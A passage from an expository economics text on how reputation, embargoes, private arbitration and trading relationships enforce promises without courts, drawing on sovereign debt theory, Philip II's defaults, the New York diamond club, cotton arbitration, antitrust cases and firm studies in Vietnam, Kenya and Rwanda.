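| Good year | Pays 100 in interest and 100 of the debt, so he gives up 200 | Deposits 100 in a foreign bank, so he gives up 100 |
| Bad year | Borrows 100 and pays 90 in interest, so he receives 10 | Withdraws his deposit with interest, so he receives 110 |

Defaulting leaves the ruler 100 better off every year, because he no longer pays interest on a debt of 1,000 and his savings cover the bad years as well as the loans did. Lenders who foresee this will not lend to him in the first place.

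The proof also holds when the borrower's income is unpredictable. He then uses the money he would have repaid to buy insurance abroad, paying in advance so that nobody has to trust him. In terms of the basic condition, saving abroad is such a good outside option that losing access to loans does him no harm.

Bulow and Rogoff concluded that lenders to small countries must be able to punish default by means other than refusing new loans, such as seizing the country's foreign assets or obstructing its trade. The country will then repay debts up to the amount it would lose from these penalties, but a good repayment record does not increase how much it can borrow.

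The argument assumes that many lenders compete for the borrower's business, that foreign banks keep their promises to him, and that a default does not damage his other relationships. Cole and Kehoe (1997), in *Models of Sovereign Debt*, dropped the third assumption. They showed that reputation can support large debts if a government that cheats its lenders also looks untrustworthy to everyone else. Bulow and Rogoff had allowed for such wider damage, but they held that a country could borrow no more than it would lose from it.

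### Philip II and the Genoese bankers

Philip II of Spain (reigned 1556–1598) stopped paying his bankers four times and still found lenders. He was almost constantly at war, and some of his income depended on silver fleets from America that did not always arrive. *Lending to the Borrower from Hell* (Drelichman and Voth, 2011) examines 438 of his short-term loan contracts from 1566 to 1600. Genoese bankers supplied about two-thirds of the money.

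In September 1575 Philip suspended payments on 12.3 million ducats of debt, nearly twice his annual revenue. The Genoese stopped lending to him, and no other banker took their place.

The king could not easily escape a lending cut-off by saving abroad, because foreign bankers did not always return his money. In 1567 Tomás de Marín, a Genoese banker, accepted a deposit of 300,000 ducats from him in Milan and failed to repay it. The king also had few other ways to borrow. To issue more long-term bonds he needed the consent of the Cortes, an assembly that represented the main cities of Castile, and the same Genoese bankers sold most of those bonds.

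Philip tried to divide the Genoese by offering better terms on old debts to anyone who made him a new loan. He negotiated at length with two of the leading bankers, Lorenzo Spinola and Nicolao de Grimaldo, but neither made a separate deal. Drelichman and Voth think the bankers' business ties held the group together. Families lent jointly, held collateral for each other's loans and passed on each other's repayments. In 1569, for example, a Spinola and a Centurión lent the king 80,000 ducats, and six other Genoese bankers were to make half the repayments. If the two lenders had abandoned the others after a default, the six could have kept that money.

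The Fuggers, a German banking family outside this network, had a different reason to refuse. Philip exempted them from the default because he needed them to move money to his army in Flanders. In 1576 their agent in Spain suggested a new loan, but Hans Fugger wrote to his brother that the Spaniards would "suck us dry" and then treat the family like the Genoese. Drelichman and Voth consider this fear reasonable because the king needed more than the Fuggers could lend. He would eventually have to settle with the Genoese, and he could then default on the Fuggers. As in the law-merchant model, outsiders avoided a defaulter to protect themselves, so nobody had to punish outsiders for dealing with him.

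In the 1577 settlement, Philip agreed to repay an average of 62 per cent of what he owed, in long-term bonds backed by new taxes, and the bankers lent him another 4.2 million ducats. After his default in 1596, the bankers lost only about 20 per cent. The same families kept lending throughout, and Drelichman and Voth find that they made a profit overall. The bankers could make Philip negotiate but could not make him repay in full.

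#### What ended the default?

The Genoese also stopped transferring money to Flanders, where Spanish troops mutinied and sacked Antwerp in 1576. The economist James Conklin argued that this forced Philip to settle, which would support Bulow and Rogoff's view that lenders need an additional penalty. Drelichman and Voth found that the stoppage failed. Other bankers carried money for the king, and about 1.25 million ducats a year reached Flanders, up from 1.1 million a year in the four years before the default. They attribute the mutiny and the sack to the death of the Spanish governor, which left nobody in control.

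Álvarez-Nogal and Chamley (2015), in *Philip II against the Cortes and the credit freeze of 1575-1577*, think that the king stopped paying his Genoese bankers to put pressure on the cities in the Cortes, not to cheat the bankers. The cities paid him a fixed sum in taxes and had resisted when he tried to triple it in 1574. The Genoese had borrowed much of the money they lent him from people in Castile, so when he stopped paying them, they could not pay their own creditors. Credit dried up and the trade fairs at Medina del Campo stopped. Philip meanwhile protected the Genoese from lawsuits by those creditors.

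After more than two years the cities agreed to double their payments, and the king immediately lifted the suspension, although he and the bankers had settled their terms nine months earlier. This timing is strong evidence that the end of the default depended on the tax vote and not only on the bankers' refusal to lend. That refusal may still explain why he settled with them instead of repudiating the debt. But the new taxes also made a settlement affordable, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

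### Reputation over three centuries

Michael Tomz's *Reputation and International Cooperation* (2007) covers a much longer period of government borrowing. As Drelichman and Voth report, Tomz found that lenders and their governments rarely imposed direct sanctions on defaulters. Countries that kept paying in the 1930s worried mainly about future access to credit and had little fear of invasion or trade sanctions. Investor handbooks also focused on each government's repayment record. If investors cared about that record, Bulow and Rogoff's conclusion that it does not help a country borrow looks too strong.

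The evidence is mixed. Bulow and Rogoff cite historical studies by Eichengreen and by Lindert and Morton finding that a country's access to loans did not seem to depend on its past repayments. Drelichman and Voth mention research suggesting that armed intervention by the United States affected Latin American bond markets in the nineteenth century. Another study found that trade between creditor and debtor countries fell during debt renegotiations over the last half-century. The fall could be a penalty, but a country in financial trouble might trade less anyway.

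### When rulers gave in

Rulers held out most easily when somebody else would supply what the embargo withheld. In 1137 the merchants of Pisa stopped trading with Sicily after its ruler confiscated their goods, but the Genoese and Venetians carried on. Venice later had the same difficulty in Alexandria and Beirut, where merchants from smaller trading nations kept trading. Even a temporary shortage could be enough to make a ruler give in if he could not wait. Norway could not replace German grain quickly enough, and Philip could not replace his Genoese lenders while he had an army to pay.

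How much a ruler had to concede also mattered. The ruler of Sicily only had to cancel a surcharge, and Philip's bankers accepted a large loss. An embargo is easier to win when its organizers demand less, but a ruler who expects to keep a third of what he owes has less reason to pay on time.

Some of the apparent successes are hard to judge because the ruler also faced military force. In 1556, during a quarrel with the pope, Philip banned financial transfers between Castile and Rome. The pope made peace a year later. He had lost an important source of revenue, but a Spanish army was also outside Rome.

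These measures often hurt people who had not broken the promise. Ordinary Norwegians went hungry in 1284, and Castilian merchants could not get credit because their king had stopped paying foreigners. Such suffering puts pressure on a ruler only if he cares about his subjects or needs something from them.

It was also easier to get a ruler to make a new promise than to keep it. In 1344 the ruler of Tabriz sent ambassadors to Genoa, offering compensation and better treatment. Genoa lifted its embargo and its merchants hurried back, but attackers robbed many of them and killed others. The merchants lost goods worth 200,000 lire. When a later ruler invited the Genoese and Venetians to return, they asked for guarantees he could not give and stayed away.

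## Diamond dealers and cotton merchants who arbitrate and expel

In the law-merchant model, a judge who cannot enforce payment keeps a list of traders with unpaid judgments, and other traders avoid them. The New York Diamond Dealers Club has worked in much the same way. *Opting Out of the Legal System* (Bernstein 1992) described how the club's 2,000 members traded on a handshake and settled their disputes privately, even though New York has plenty of courts.

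### A sale on credit

The De Beers cartel then controlled at least 80 per cent of the world's uncut diamonds. Ten times a year it sold them by the box to between 150 and 200 chosen dealers in London, who had to pay within seven days. A manufacturer needed three or four months to cut, polish and sell the contents of a box, and up to 40 per cent of polished stones sold in November and December. Most traders therefore needed credit. Sellers could offer it more cheaply than banks because they knew the buyers' reputations. They commonly allowed 30 or 60 days, about as long as it takes to cut a stone.

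A buyer made an offer on a stone, and the seller or his broker sealed the stone in an envelope with the terms written on it. The buyer signed across the seal, and his offer stood until one o'clock the next day. The seller accepted with the words "mazel and broche", which mean luck and blessing. The written terms also stopped the broker from reporting a lower offer and keeping the difference, which a Maghribi merchant's agent in Palermo could do. If the parties were at the club, an employee then weighed the stone, the parties added the price and payment terms to the weight slip, and the buyer took the diamond away before paying for it.

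### When the buyer does not pay

Every member agreed on joining the club to bring his diamond disputes with other members to its arbitrators, dealers elected by the membership. A member who sued instead risked a fine or expulsion. An unpaid seller filed a complaint and paid a small fee, and a panel tried to get the two sides to settle. Members filed about 150 complaints a year, and only 30 to 40 went to judgment. The arbitrators ruled within ten days of a hearing and gave no reasons. If the buyer did not attend, they ruled without him.

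The diamond dealers' arbitrators could award more than the victim's loss. In one case, a dealer accused another of stealing a stone, then remembered where he had put it and apologised. By then the whole club had heard the accusation. The arbitrators ordered the accuser to apologise publicly and to give $50,000 to a Jewish charity.

The loser had ten working days to pay. The club kept the case secret if he paid on time. Otherwise, it posted his photograph and the ruling in the clubrooms and informed the other exchanges in the World Federation of Diamond Bourses, whose 20 members had promised to enforce each other's rulings. The club could also suspend or expel him. If he went bankrupt, the club's rules still required him to arrange to repay his debts in full, whatever a civil court had decided.

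Keeping an arbitration ruling secret gives the loser a reason to pay. Suppose a dealer owes 100 and would lose future business worth 270 if other dealers heard that he had defaulted. He can keep all of that business by paying while the ruling is still secret, but once gossip has driven it away, paying may not win it back. In practice, dealers gossiped "like a bunch of old ladies," and unusual cases leaked.

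The arbitrators suspended members more often than they expelled them. An expelled dealer had nothing more to lose by fighting the club in court. He could reapply after two years, but the club had a long waiting list and did not routinely readmit expelled members.

### Why not sue?

Bernstein thought that courts served the diamond trade poorly because they were slow and awarded too little. A lawsuit in New York could take three years. Meanwhile, the unpaid seller might have no money to buy stones, and judges rarely compensated him for the deals he missed because nobody could say what he would have earned. Other dealers might also refuse him credit until the dispute was over. A lawsuit also exposed the workings of a secretive business, which damaged a dealer's reputation even if he was in the right.

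Richman (2006), in *How Community Institutions Create Economic Advantage*, gives a blunter reason. Diamonds are easy to hide and to sell anywhere in the world, so a thief can disappear before a judge acts. A broker carrying stones worth $200,000 might earn a commission of 1 or 2 per cent ($2,000 to $4,000), so stealing them would bring him as much money as 50 to 100 such commissions. The club's arbitrators cannot catch him either. One dealer told Richman that if a debtor does not want to pay, "there's no real way to get it from him".

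Dealers could get around slow judges and low damages by using any competent arbitrator and asking a court to enforce the result, but if the problem is that people flee, they need something that deters flight. Richman (2012), in *Norms and Law*, argues that scholars have confused these two situations. Ordinary arbitration relies on the state to enforce it, whereas he thinks that systems like the diamond club's exist mainly to enforce promises that the state cannot.

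Bernstein also believed that reputation did more than the tribunal to keep dealers honest. Dealers insisted that they gave non-members the same terms as members, even though non-members had not agreed to arbitrate. This is useful evidence, but a comparison of actual prices would be more convincing than the dealers' own account.

### Families and congregations

Richman divides the New York trade into two groups. Most dealers and jewellery manufacturers belong to family firms and expect to pass the business on. Their children inherit their reputations too, so a man about to retire still has a lot to lose, particularly if several relatives are in the trade. Inheritance therefore largely solves the last-period problem.

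Many brokers and cutters, by contrast, are ultra-Orthodox Jews with little money and no firm to pass on. They hope to give up work for religious study, and would rather their sons studied than sold diamonds. They are deterred from running off with the stones by the prospect of losing their life in the community. Most start work only after years of study, when they already have wives and children there. The community can deny a cheat a role in daily prayers or a place for his children at a selective school, and his disgrace can hurt his children's marriage prospects. A rabbinical court can also impose penalties, including, in rare cases, excommunication.

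Richman found similar ties in India, where the Palanpuri Jains, a religious minority from one town in Gujarat, made up over 95 per cent of the members of the national gem and jewellery export council. One merchant there complained that his firm had stayed small because he had no brother to send to Antwerp.

The Indian case supports Richman's argument, but both communities were already successful in diamonds when he studied them. A stricter test would include equally close communities that tried the trade and failed. His claim that cheating was extremely rare also relies largely on what dealers acknowledged rather than on a count of thefts.

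### Cotton merchants and their rulebook

Cotton merchants have fewer family ties than diamond dealers, and their goods are too bulky to smuggle out of the country. Their temptation is to break a contract when the price moves. A merchant who has promised to deliver cotton at 60 cents a pound will regret it if the price rises to 80. Bernstein (2001), in *Private Commercial Law in the Cotton Industry*, studied the American trade, which has run its own arbitration since the mid-1800s. Its associations have written trading rules and arbitrators who explain their decisions in writing, and they circulate notices about members who do not comply. She found that traders obeyed the rulings promptly and that the system had survived years of extreme price swings.

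Private arbitration can therefore work without the close family and religious ties of 47th Street. Those ties may still be necessary where a trader can easily run off with the goods, so the cotton study does not refute Richman. But it suggests that saving time and legal costs can be reason enough for a trade to set up its own tribunal.

Written rules also make it safer to be lenient. Under American commercial law, a judge can interpret a contract in light of how the two firms have behaved in the past, so a mill that accepts one late delivery may find it harder to reject the next. Bernstein found that the private system made such favours less risky. Mills told her that they tried to settle before going to arbitration. Some traders punished a breach by refusing to deal for a fixed period, or by spreading a little gossip, and then resumed normal trade.

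A formal notice is more useful than gossip to traders who were not involved. They learn from gossip only that two firms have quarrelled, and each must decide whom to believe. In Shasta County, nobody could settle whether Heinz had shot Ellis's cows. A notice of non-compliance reports that a firm lost its case and did not pay. Every member receives the same information at about the same time, and the firm knows what it must do to clear its name.

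Cotton traders can also learn the limits of acceptable conduct from their arbitrators' written opinions. The diamond club's arbitrators published no reasons, which caused trouble when a new treatment made flaws in a stone invisible to the naked eye. A dealer sold a treated stone without saying so, and the arbitrators cancelled the sale but fined him very little, because the treatment was too new for him to have known to ask about it. They meant to fine later offenders heavily, but other dealers who heard about the small fine could have concluded that the club did not much mind such sales.

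### How the diamond system weakened

The diamond trade has since grown and become more scattered. By 2006, according to Richman, De Beers controlled about 65 per cent of uncut diamonds, and Indian workers polished nine in ten stones, most of them small. Antwerp remained the main market for the first resale of De Beers stones, and Dubai later became another important centre for uncut diamonds. In New York, the Indian share of the club's membership rose from 2 per cent in the late 1980s to about 15 per cent.

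*An Autopsy of Cooperation* (Richman 2017) reports that merchants had come to trust each other less and, as a result, had lost confidence in the industry's arbitration. Falling profits are one likely cause. Bernstein had earlier noticed that grading certificates and a published price list let newcomers in and squeezed manufacturers' margins. A dealer who earns less from honest trade has less to lose by cheating, even if every exchange still displays his photograph as a sanction. New centres also give a cheat more places to sell, and buyers there may not belong to any exchange.

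Some recent disputes were too large for the old methods, or involved people outside the club. Bernstein had argued that the temptation to break a very large contract mattered little in practice because the biggest stones usually went to public auction, but auction buyers can default too. The Forward's *Jewish Diamond Dealer Isaac Wolf Welches on $83M 'Pink Star'* reports that a New York cutter bid a record $83 million for a pink diamond at Sotheby's and then could not pay. Sotheby's was left with the stone, which it valued at about $72 million.

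The state has also stepped in when the alleged victims were dealers. Offenhartz (2024) reported in *New York diamond dealer indicted in scheme to swindle dealers of $460,000* on a man accused of pocketing other dealers' diamonds and replacing them with laboratory-grown ones. One indictment does not establish a trend, but substitutes that are hard to tell from natural ones make cheating harder to detect, which weakens the threat of expulsion.

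Cotton's private system has had similar problems abroad. During what it called the worst economic period in 25 years, Cotton Grower's *Harmonization of Rules in International Cotton Trade* complained that textile production in developing countries had grown faster than respect for arbitration awards. A mill has less to fear from the associations' notices if it can buy cotton from merchants who don't belong to them.

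### Expelled for publishing prices

An association can also use its power against someone who has broken no promise. Martin Rapaport published a list of diamond prices, though many dealers preferred to keep prices to themselves. In the early 1980s the club expelled him, officially because he had told the press that diamond dealers would sell to the devil. It also sued him for price-fixing and asked a Jewish court to bar him from the community until he stopped publishing.

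Rapaport challenged his expulsion in court, and the publicity led the Federal Trade Commission to investigate the club. The commission dropped the investigation, and the club settled with him and took him back. By 1992 he was one of its arbitrators. Bernstein concluded that the club could not drive him out of the industry because he had not cheated anyone, so dealers had no business reason to avoid him. That fits the law-merchant model, in which people shun a cheat out of ordinary caution. But Rapaport also sold something the trade turned out to want and could afford a legal fight, and a small broker without those advantages might have lost his living.

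### The dress designers' boycott

American antitrust law limits what such groups can do. The leading case concerns the Fashion Originators' Guild of America, an association of dress and fabric makers. In the 1930s the law generally let anyone copy a dress design, and cheap copies appeared soon after the originals. Guild members agreed not to sell to shops that stocked copies.

The Guild sent investigators into shops and ran tribunals, with a right of appeal, to decide whether a dress was a copy. It audited its members' books and fined those who broke the boycott, so it had the power over members that Greif thought an embargo needed. In 1936 its members sold more than 60 per cent of the women's garments that wholesaled at $10.75 or more. Over 12,000 retailers had signed agreements to cooperate, more than half of them only because the Guild threatened to cut them off.

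The Federal Trade Commission ordered the Guild to stop, and in 1941 the Supreme Court upheld the order unanimously. The Guild had wanted to prove that copying did great harm, but the Court held that this was irrelevant. Competitors could not band together to suppress copying even if state law treated it as a wrong. Justice Hugo Black called the Guild "an extra-governmental agency" with its own courts.

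The Guild's mistake was to invent a prohibition that Congress had not enacted and impose it on the rest of the market. A diamond dealer who ignores an award, by contrast, has broken his own promises to the seller and the club. A fairer hearing would not have saved the Guild, which already gave shops more of a hearing than the church courts gave most debtors.

Consent to arbitration is not always a defence, however. In 1930 the Supreme Court struck down a scheme in which ten film distributors, who controlled about 60 per cent of the films shown in the United States, would deal only with cinemas that agreed to arbitrate. The distributors acted together against any cinema that refused to obey an award. The Court objected to competitors using their combined power to force these terms on cinemas.

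### When an association may expel someone

A firm acting alone can usually choose its customers, but American courts automatically condemn some agreements between competitors to exclude someone. They judge other such agreements by the "rule of reason", which means weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

For decades after the Guild's defeat, courts often condemned boycotts automatically. The Supreme Court narrowed this practice in 1985, in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery*. A buying cooperative of office-supply shops had expelled a member without notice, a hearing or an explanation. The Court held that the expulsion was not automatically illegal, because the member had not shown that the cooperative had market power or controlled something that shops needed to compete. The lack of a hearing did not change this. A year later the Court added that automatic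 condemnation generally applied when powerful firms cut off suppliers or customers to stop them from dealing with a competitor.

The threat of expulsion is strongest when a member has nowhere else to trade, but that is also when a court is most likely to find that the association has market power. The diamond club faces this risk because its members handled about 80 per cent of the uncut diamonds entering the United States in 1992. Competing suppliers who jointly cut off an AI developer would face it too.

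According to *An Essay on Diamonds, Trust, and Antitrust*, Richman wants courts to apply the rule of reason to certain boycotts that make up for "court failures". This would protect a trade that shuns people who don't pay their debts. But almost any group can describe its boycott as a remedy for something the courts neglect, as the dress designers did. Judges would have to distinguish enforcing members' own promises from suppressing competition, and the Rapaport affair shows that one club can do both.

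### How much these systems rely on courts

New York courts refuse to hear a case when a member of the diamond dealers' club sues in breach of his agreement to arbitrate. They can also confirm the club's awards, which gives an award the same force as a court judgment, and the club's rules then make the loser pay an extra 15 per cent towards the winner's legal costs. The Independent Institute's review of Richman's book *Stateless Commerce* therefore goes too far when it describes the diamond market as close to a utopia in which trade depends neither on law nor on its shadow.

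When Bernstein studied the trade, winners rarely needed to ask a court to confirm an award, partly because a confirmation hearing would have made the loser's default public. But as with the Maghribi traders' few lawsuits, the small number of cases does not prove that courts were unimportant. When more money is at stake, the winner may also want a court's backing. The law firm Steptoe reports that a federal judge confirmed its client's award, reportedly more than $100 million, in a dispute between two diamond companies.

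Courts also protect members from unfair arbitrators, though they do not reconsider who was right. One New York court set aside an award because of private communications with an arbitrator. In another case, after a letter circulated in the largely Jewish club accusing one party of sympathy for the Palestine Liberation Organization, the court sent the dispute to an independent arbitrator.

Better courts could still undermine the private system. Masten and Prüfer (2014), in *On the Evolution of Collective Enforcement Institutions*, modelled trade in which communities and courts enforce promises. They found that each tends to support different kinds of deals, but that courts weaken community enforcement. Baker and his co-authors found a similar effect between two parties, where a good formal contract can leave someone too well off after breaking an informal promise to be deterred from breaking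 it.

Israel's diamond exchange has since put a retired judge in charge of arbitrating disputes of $400,000 or more, according to the trade magazine JCK. A spokeswoman quoted in National Jeweler's *Retired judge now to settle disputes at diamond exchange* said the change would increase the Israeli legal system's confidence in the exchange's rulings.

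## Firms in Vietnam, Kenya and Rwanda trading without reliable courts

Since the 1990s, economists have studied how firms trade in several countries where courts offer little help to a cheated firm. Unlike historians of medieval trade, they have been able to ask managers which customers get credit and to follow individual shipments through customs records.

### Who gets credit in Vietnam

Private business grew quickly in Vietnam after the government's market reforms of 1986, and the courts did not keep up. For *Interfirm Relationships and Informal Credit in Vietnam* (1999), McMillan and Woodruff surveyed 259 non-state manufacturers in Hanoi and Ho Chi Minh City between 1995 and 1997. The median firm had 32 employees. Of the managers asked, 91 per cent said a court could not enforce a contract with a customer.

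The survey measured trust by trade credit, the share of a bill that a customer pays after delivery. Across 224 relationships with private customers, the average was 38 per cent. Nearly half of the customers got no credit, and about a fifth paid the whole bill after delivery. McMillan and Woodruff looked for what distinguished the trusted customers, after allowing for differences between industries and between the two cities.

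| Circumstance | Difference in the share of the bill paid after delivery |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer's main competitor is within a kilometre | 13 percentage points lower |
| The two firms have traded for two years, compared with a new relationship | 14 points higher |
| The manufacturer first heard of the customer through other firms or a business association | 10 to 20 points higher |
| The manufacturer talks to the customer's other suppliers at least monthly | About 20 points higher |

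A customer who can easily buy the same goods elsewhere is a riskier person to give credit to, because he loses less if the supplier stops selling to him. This explains the first result, which is the most surprising because competition might be expected to make suppliers offer more credit. Family ties made no reliable difference to the credit that manufacturers gave.

These are correlations in a sample of fairly successful firms, since all of them came from the membership lists of the national chamber of commerce. Each firm answered questions about its oldest surviving customer, which leaves out customers who defaulted and disappeared. Part of the apparent effect of time could also arise because firms that trusted each other from the start stayed together longer.

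### Did firms shun customers who had cheated someone else?

The survey did not measure how often this happened. McMillan and Woodruff inferred that firms used the threat from how the effects in the table changed as relationships aged.

A manufacturer who had visited a customer's premises before the first sale gave the customer about 10 points more credit after one year, but only 1 point more after three. By then the manufacturer knew from experience whether the customer paid, so what he had learned on the visit no longer mattered. Customers the manufacturer had found through other firms got 8 extra points after one year and 13 after four. This effect should have faded too if contacts with other firms were useful only for checking new customers. McMillan and Woodruff concluded that these customers also paid because other suppliers might punish them for a default.

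That is a reasonable guess, but contacts can supply useful information at any stage. A manufacturer who talks to a customer's other suppliers every month may hear that the customer has stopped paying them, and may demand cash out of caution, without meaning to punish anyone. The estimates over time are also imprecise, and few of the relationships were more than four years old.

The difference between small and large firms is better evidence for the threat of exclusion. Among manufacturers with 50 or fewer employees, those that talked regularly to a customer's other suppliers gave 31 points more credit. Larger firms showed no such link, perhaps because losing a large supplier hurts a customer more, even if no other supplier stops dealing with it.

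Boycotts seem to have been uncommon. In a companion article, *Dispute Prevention without Courts in Vietnam* (1999), McMillan and Woodruff report that firms were often willing to renegotiate after a breach and that community sanctions were only "occasionally invoked". Firms made up for this weaker deterrent partly by checking their trading partners carefully.

Relying on familiar partners can also mean paying higher prices. In the survey, managers said what they would do if an unknown firm offered a 10 per cent discount on something they already bought. Only 29 per cent would have switched to the new supplier, while 53 per cent would have bought from both suppliers and 19 per cent would have refused the offer.

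### What a rose exporter gives up to keep a buyer

*The Value of Relationships* (Macchiavello and Morjaria, 2015) estimates how much trading relationships are worth to Kenyan rose exporters, which a survey of credit does not show. The exporters can sell either to regular foreign buyers or at the Dutch flower auctions, which inspect the roses and make sure that the seller gets paid. A regular buyer could refuse to pay by claiming that the roses arrived in poor condition, and a court could not easily find out whether he was lying. Of 74 growers surveyed, only 32 had a written contract with their main buyer, and most of those contracts did not specify volumes, quality or delivery dates.

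Regular buyers pay about the same price all season, whereas auction prices rise sharply around Valentine's Day. An exporter who keeps supplying a regular buyer that week gives up the difference. If he has promised 10,000 roses at 10 cents each and the auction price is 16 cents, he could earn an extra €600 by sending them to the auction. If he delivers them to the buyer instead, keeping the relationship must be worth at least €600 to him.

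The buyer is also tempted to cheat, because once he has the roses he could keep the €1,000 he owes. If he pays, the relationship must be worth at least that much to him. His €1,000 and the extra €600 the exporter could get by selling at auction add up to €1,600, the auction price of the roses. These figures are lower bounds on the value of the relationship, because an exporter who turns down €600 might also have turned down €6,000.

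Macchiavello and Morjaria applied this reasoning to customs records of every rose shipment from August 2004 to August 2008. For each relationship, they used the week of the season when the temptation was greatest. In the last full season before the December 2007 election, the average relationship was worth at least 3.8 weeks of its usual revenue to the buyer and exporter together, and at least 1.6 weeks to the exporter alone.

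They also tested whether fear of cheating limited how much each pair traded. If it did, an unexpected 10 per cent rise in the auction price should lead a pair to trade about 10 per cent fewer roses that week, which would keep the total temptation to cheat the same. The estimated fall was 9.4 per cent. This suggests that many pairs were already trading as much as their trust in each other allowed, in which case the lower bounds are close to the true values. But the data are consistent with a fall of anywhere from about 2 to 17 per cent.

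The estimated value of a relationship also rose by about half when the number of past shipments doubled. This held within the same relationship over time, so it was not just because better relationships lasted longer. Macchiavello and Morjaria attribute the increase to learning. A buyer who has received a hundred good shipments is more confident about the next one and can risk a larger order.

### Deliveries during the violence

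The violence after Kenya's disputed election made it possible to test this explanation. In January 2008, growers in the affected regions lost half their workers on average and could not supply every buyer. Their auction sales fell by about 50 per cent, but their sales to regular buyers fell by only about 16 per cent. Most of those regular buyers were paying less than the auction price, so the growers gave up money to protect the relationships.

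During the violence, exporters delivered more reliably in older relationships, but only up to about 500 past shipments. Beyond that, deliveries became less reliable again. Macchiavello and Morjaria's explanation is that a new buyer is not yet worth much trouble, while a very old one already knows that the exporter is dependable and will blame the violence for a missed delivery, so the exporter has the most to prove to buyers in between.

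The pattern rests on fewer than a hundred relationships in the affected regions. Long-standing buyers may also have agreed to wait. Macchiavello and Morjaria doubt that the relationships worked mainly as insurance, because buyers did not raise their prices to help exporters through the crisis and buyers in more valuable relationships generally got better service. Either way, the threat of lost business did not work best in the oldest relationships, where a seller's secure reputation can withstand an occasional failure.

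Some growers worked hard to keep delivering, for example by setting up camps for workers in danger. In *Electoral Violence and Supply Chain Disruptions in Kenya's Floriculture Industry*, Ksoll, Macchiavello and Morjaria found that firms with direct buyers lost less production and fewer workers than other firms. These firms may already have been better managed, so having direct buyers may not fully explain the difference.

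### When a second coffee mill opens

In Kenya the auction was always an alternative. Macchiavello and Morjaria's later study, *Competition and Relational Contracts in the Rwanda Coffee Chain* (2021), examined what happens when alternatives improve. Rwandan farmers sell coffee cherries to mills, which must process them soon after picking. A mill may lend a farmer money or fertiliser before the harvest, and the farmer may let the mill pay part of the price later. Both arrangements depend on promises that a court is unlikely to enforce.

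Macchiavello and Morjaria estimated the effects of competition using an engineering model of where a mill could sensibly be built. They compared mills whose own surroundings were equally suitable, but which had more or fewer good sites a little further away. Comparing mills only by their number of rivals would be misleading, because investors build mills where coffee grows well. Mills with more such sites around them faced more competition, made fewer of these informal arrangements with farmers and performed worse. An additional competitor also reduced the total amount of coffee that farmers sold to mills and left the farmers worse off.

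Farmers can lose from having another buyer. Suppose a mill lends a farmer fertiliser worth 20, which he repays in cherries at harvest. The arrangement creates an extra 5 a year, 4 for the farmer and 1 for the mill. If he keeps the loan and sells his cherries elsewhere, he gains 20 but loses the 4 a year in future years, which is worth 36 today at a discount factor of 0.9, so he repays.

Now a second mill opens and buys from anyone, at a price that leaves a farmer without a loan 3 a year better off than before. Even if the first mill offered the farmer the whole 5, losing the arrangement would cost him only 2 a year, or 18 in total. That is less than the 20 he could keep, so the first mill stops lending. The farmer ends up with 3 a year instead of 4, and the first mill loses its 1. He would gain overall only if the new mill's price were worth more than 4 a year to him.

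The better alternative hurts the farmer because his promise to repay is no longer believable. Competition also cuts the mills' profits, so they have less to lose by breaking their own promises. The Rwandan evidence is stronger than the Vietnamese finding about nearby competitors because it does not depend on where firms happened to locate. But it rests on the assumption that good mill sites further away affect a mill only by attracting rivals. If the same terrain also made farming or transport easier, the comparison would be less reliable.

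### Courts help strangers more than old partners

The firms in these studies had little choice but to rely on relationships. In *Courts and Relational Contracts*, Johnson, McMillan and Woodruff (2002) studied what courts add when they work moderately well, using a survey of 1,471 private manufacturers in Poland, Slovakia, Romania, Russia and Ukraine. About 68 per cent of the managers thought courts could enforce a contract, with the share ranging from 55 per cent in Ukraine to 87 per cent in Romania.

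Managers who believed in the courts gave their customers about 5 per cent more trade credit. The effect came from new relationships, with no sign of it in long-standing ones. These managers were also less likely to turn down an unknown supplier who offered a 10 per cent discount, particularly on goods made specially for them, but they were no more likely to drop an existing supplier. Courts therefore seem to help firms start trading with strangers, after which firms rely on the relationship instead. This happens quickly, since after two months customers were paying 12 percentage points more of their bills on credit.

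The study measured what managers believed about courts, and a trusting person might both believe in courts and give credit to strangers, as Johnson and colleagues acknowledge. Beliefs also did not always match behaviour. Romanian managers had the most faith in their courts, but only 30 per cent of those who had been in a dispute had used a court in the latest one, the lowest share in the five countries. Still, belief is the right thing to measure in one respect, because a customer may pay on time if he merely expects a court would make him.

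Courts seem to replace some kinds of informal enforcement and support others. McMillan and Woodruff (2000), in *Private Order under Dysfunctional Public Order*, combined the Vietnamese survey with those from the other five countries. They found that family ties and gossip substituted for courts, while business networks and trade associations worked alongside them. The courts' support for the diamond club's arbitration awards fits the second pattern.

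### An experiment with watermelons

A new seller can also win trust without a court if buyers can recognise his goods and remember how good they were. Jie Bai tested this in *Melons as Lemons*, a field experiment in 60 watermelon markets in a Chinese city. Shoppers could not tell how sweet a melon was before cutting it open, and sellers did not charge more for better ones. In 40 randomly chosen markets, Bai introduced labels for sellers' best melons. Some sellers got ordinary stickers, which are common and often faked, and others got a new label cut into the rind by laser.

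Sellers with the laser label offered sweeter melons and made more profit. Because the labels were assigned at random, this is stronger evidence than the surveys provide that reputation can change how a seller behaves. But when Bai withdrew the labels, the markets went back to how they had been. She estimated that the extra profit would not have covered the cost of a laser machine for a small seller working alone.

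## Treaties enforced by withdrawing benefits

A government that breaks a treaty has little to fear from police or prisons. Critics have long argued that this means international law is not really law. Hathaway and Shapiro developed their theory of outcasting to answer them.

Hathaway and Shapiro argue that critics of international law treat the modern state as the only model of enforcement. A legal system can instead deny rule-breakers the benefits of cooperation, and it can rely on outsiders to do this. Some international bodies exclude offenders themselves, as when the World Health Organization's assembly suspends the vote of a member that does not pay its dues. But most treaties rely on the other member states to withhold something from the offender, much as medieval Iceland left the punishment of outlaws to their neighbours. Hathaway and Shapiro consider this the main way states enforce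 international law.

### Five choices about how to exclude

In the simplest arrangement, when one state breaks a treaty, the injured state may withhold the same kind of benefit in return, to about the same extent and without asking anyone's permission. In 1978 an American airline moved its Paris passengers to a smaller plane in London. France thought this broke the two countries' air agreement and sent a flight back without letting anyone off. The United States thought France had broken the agreement and ordered French airlines to submit their flight schedules to it. Normal flights resumed once the two governments agreed to arbitrate.

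This arrangement does not suit every treaty. Hathaway and Shapiro identify five choices that drafters can make, each of which answers a particular problem.

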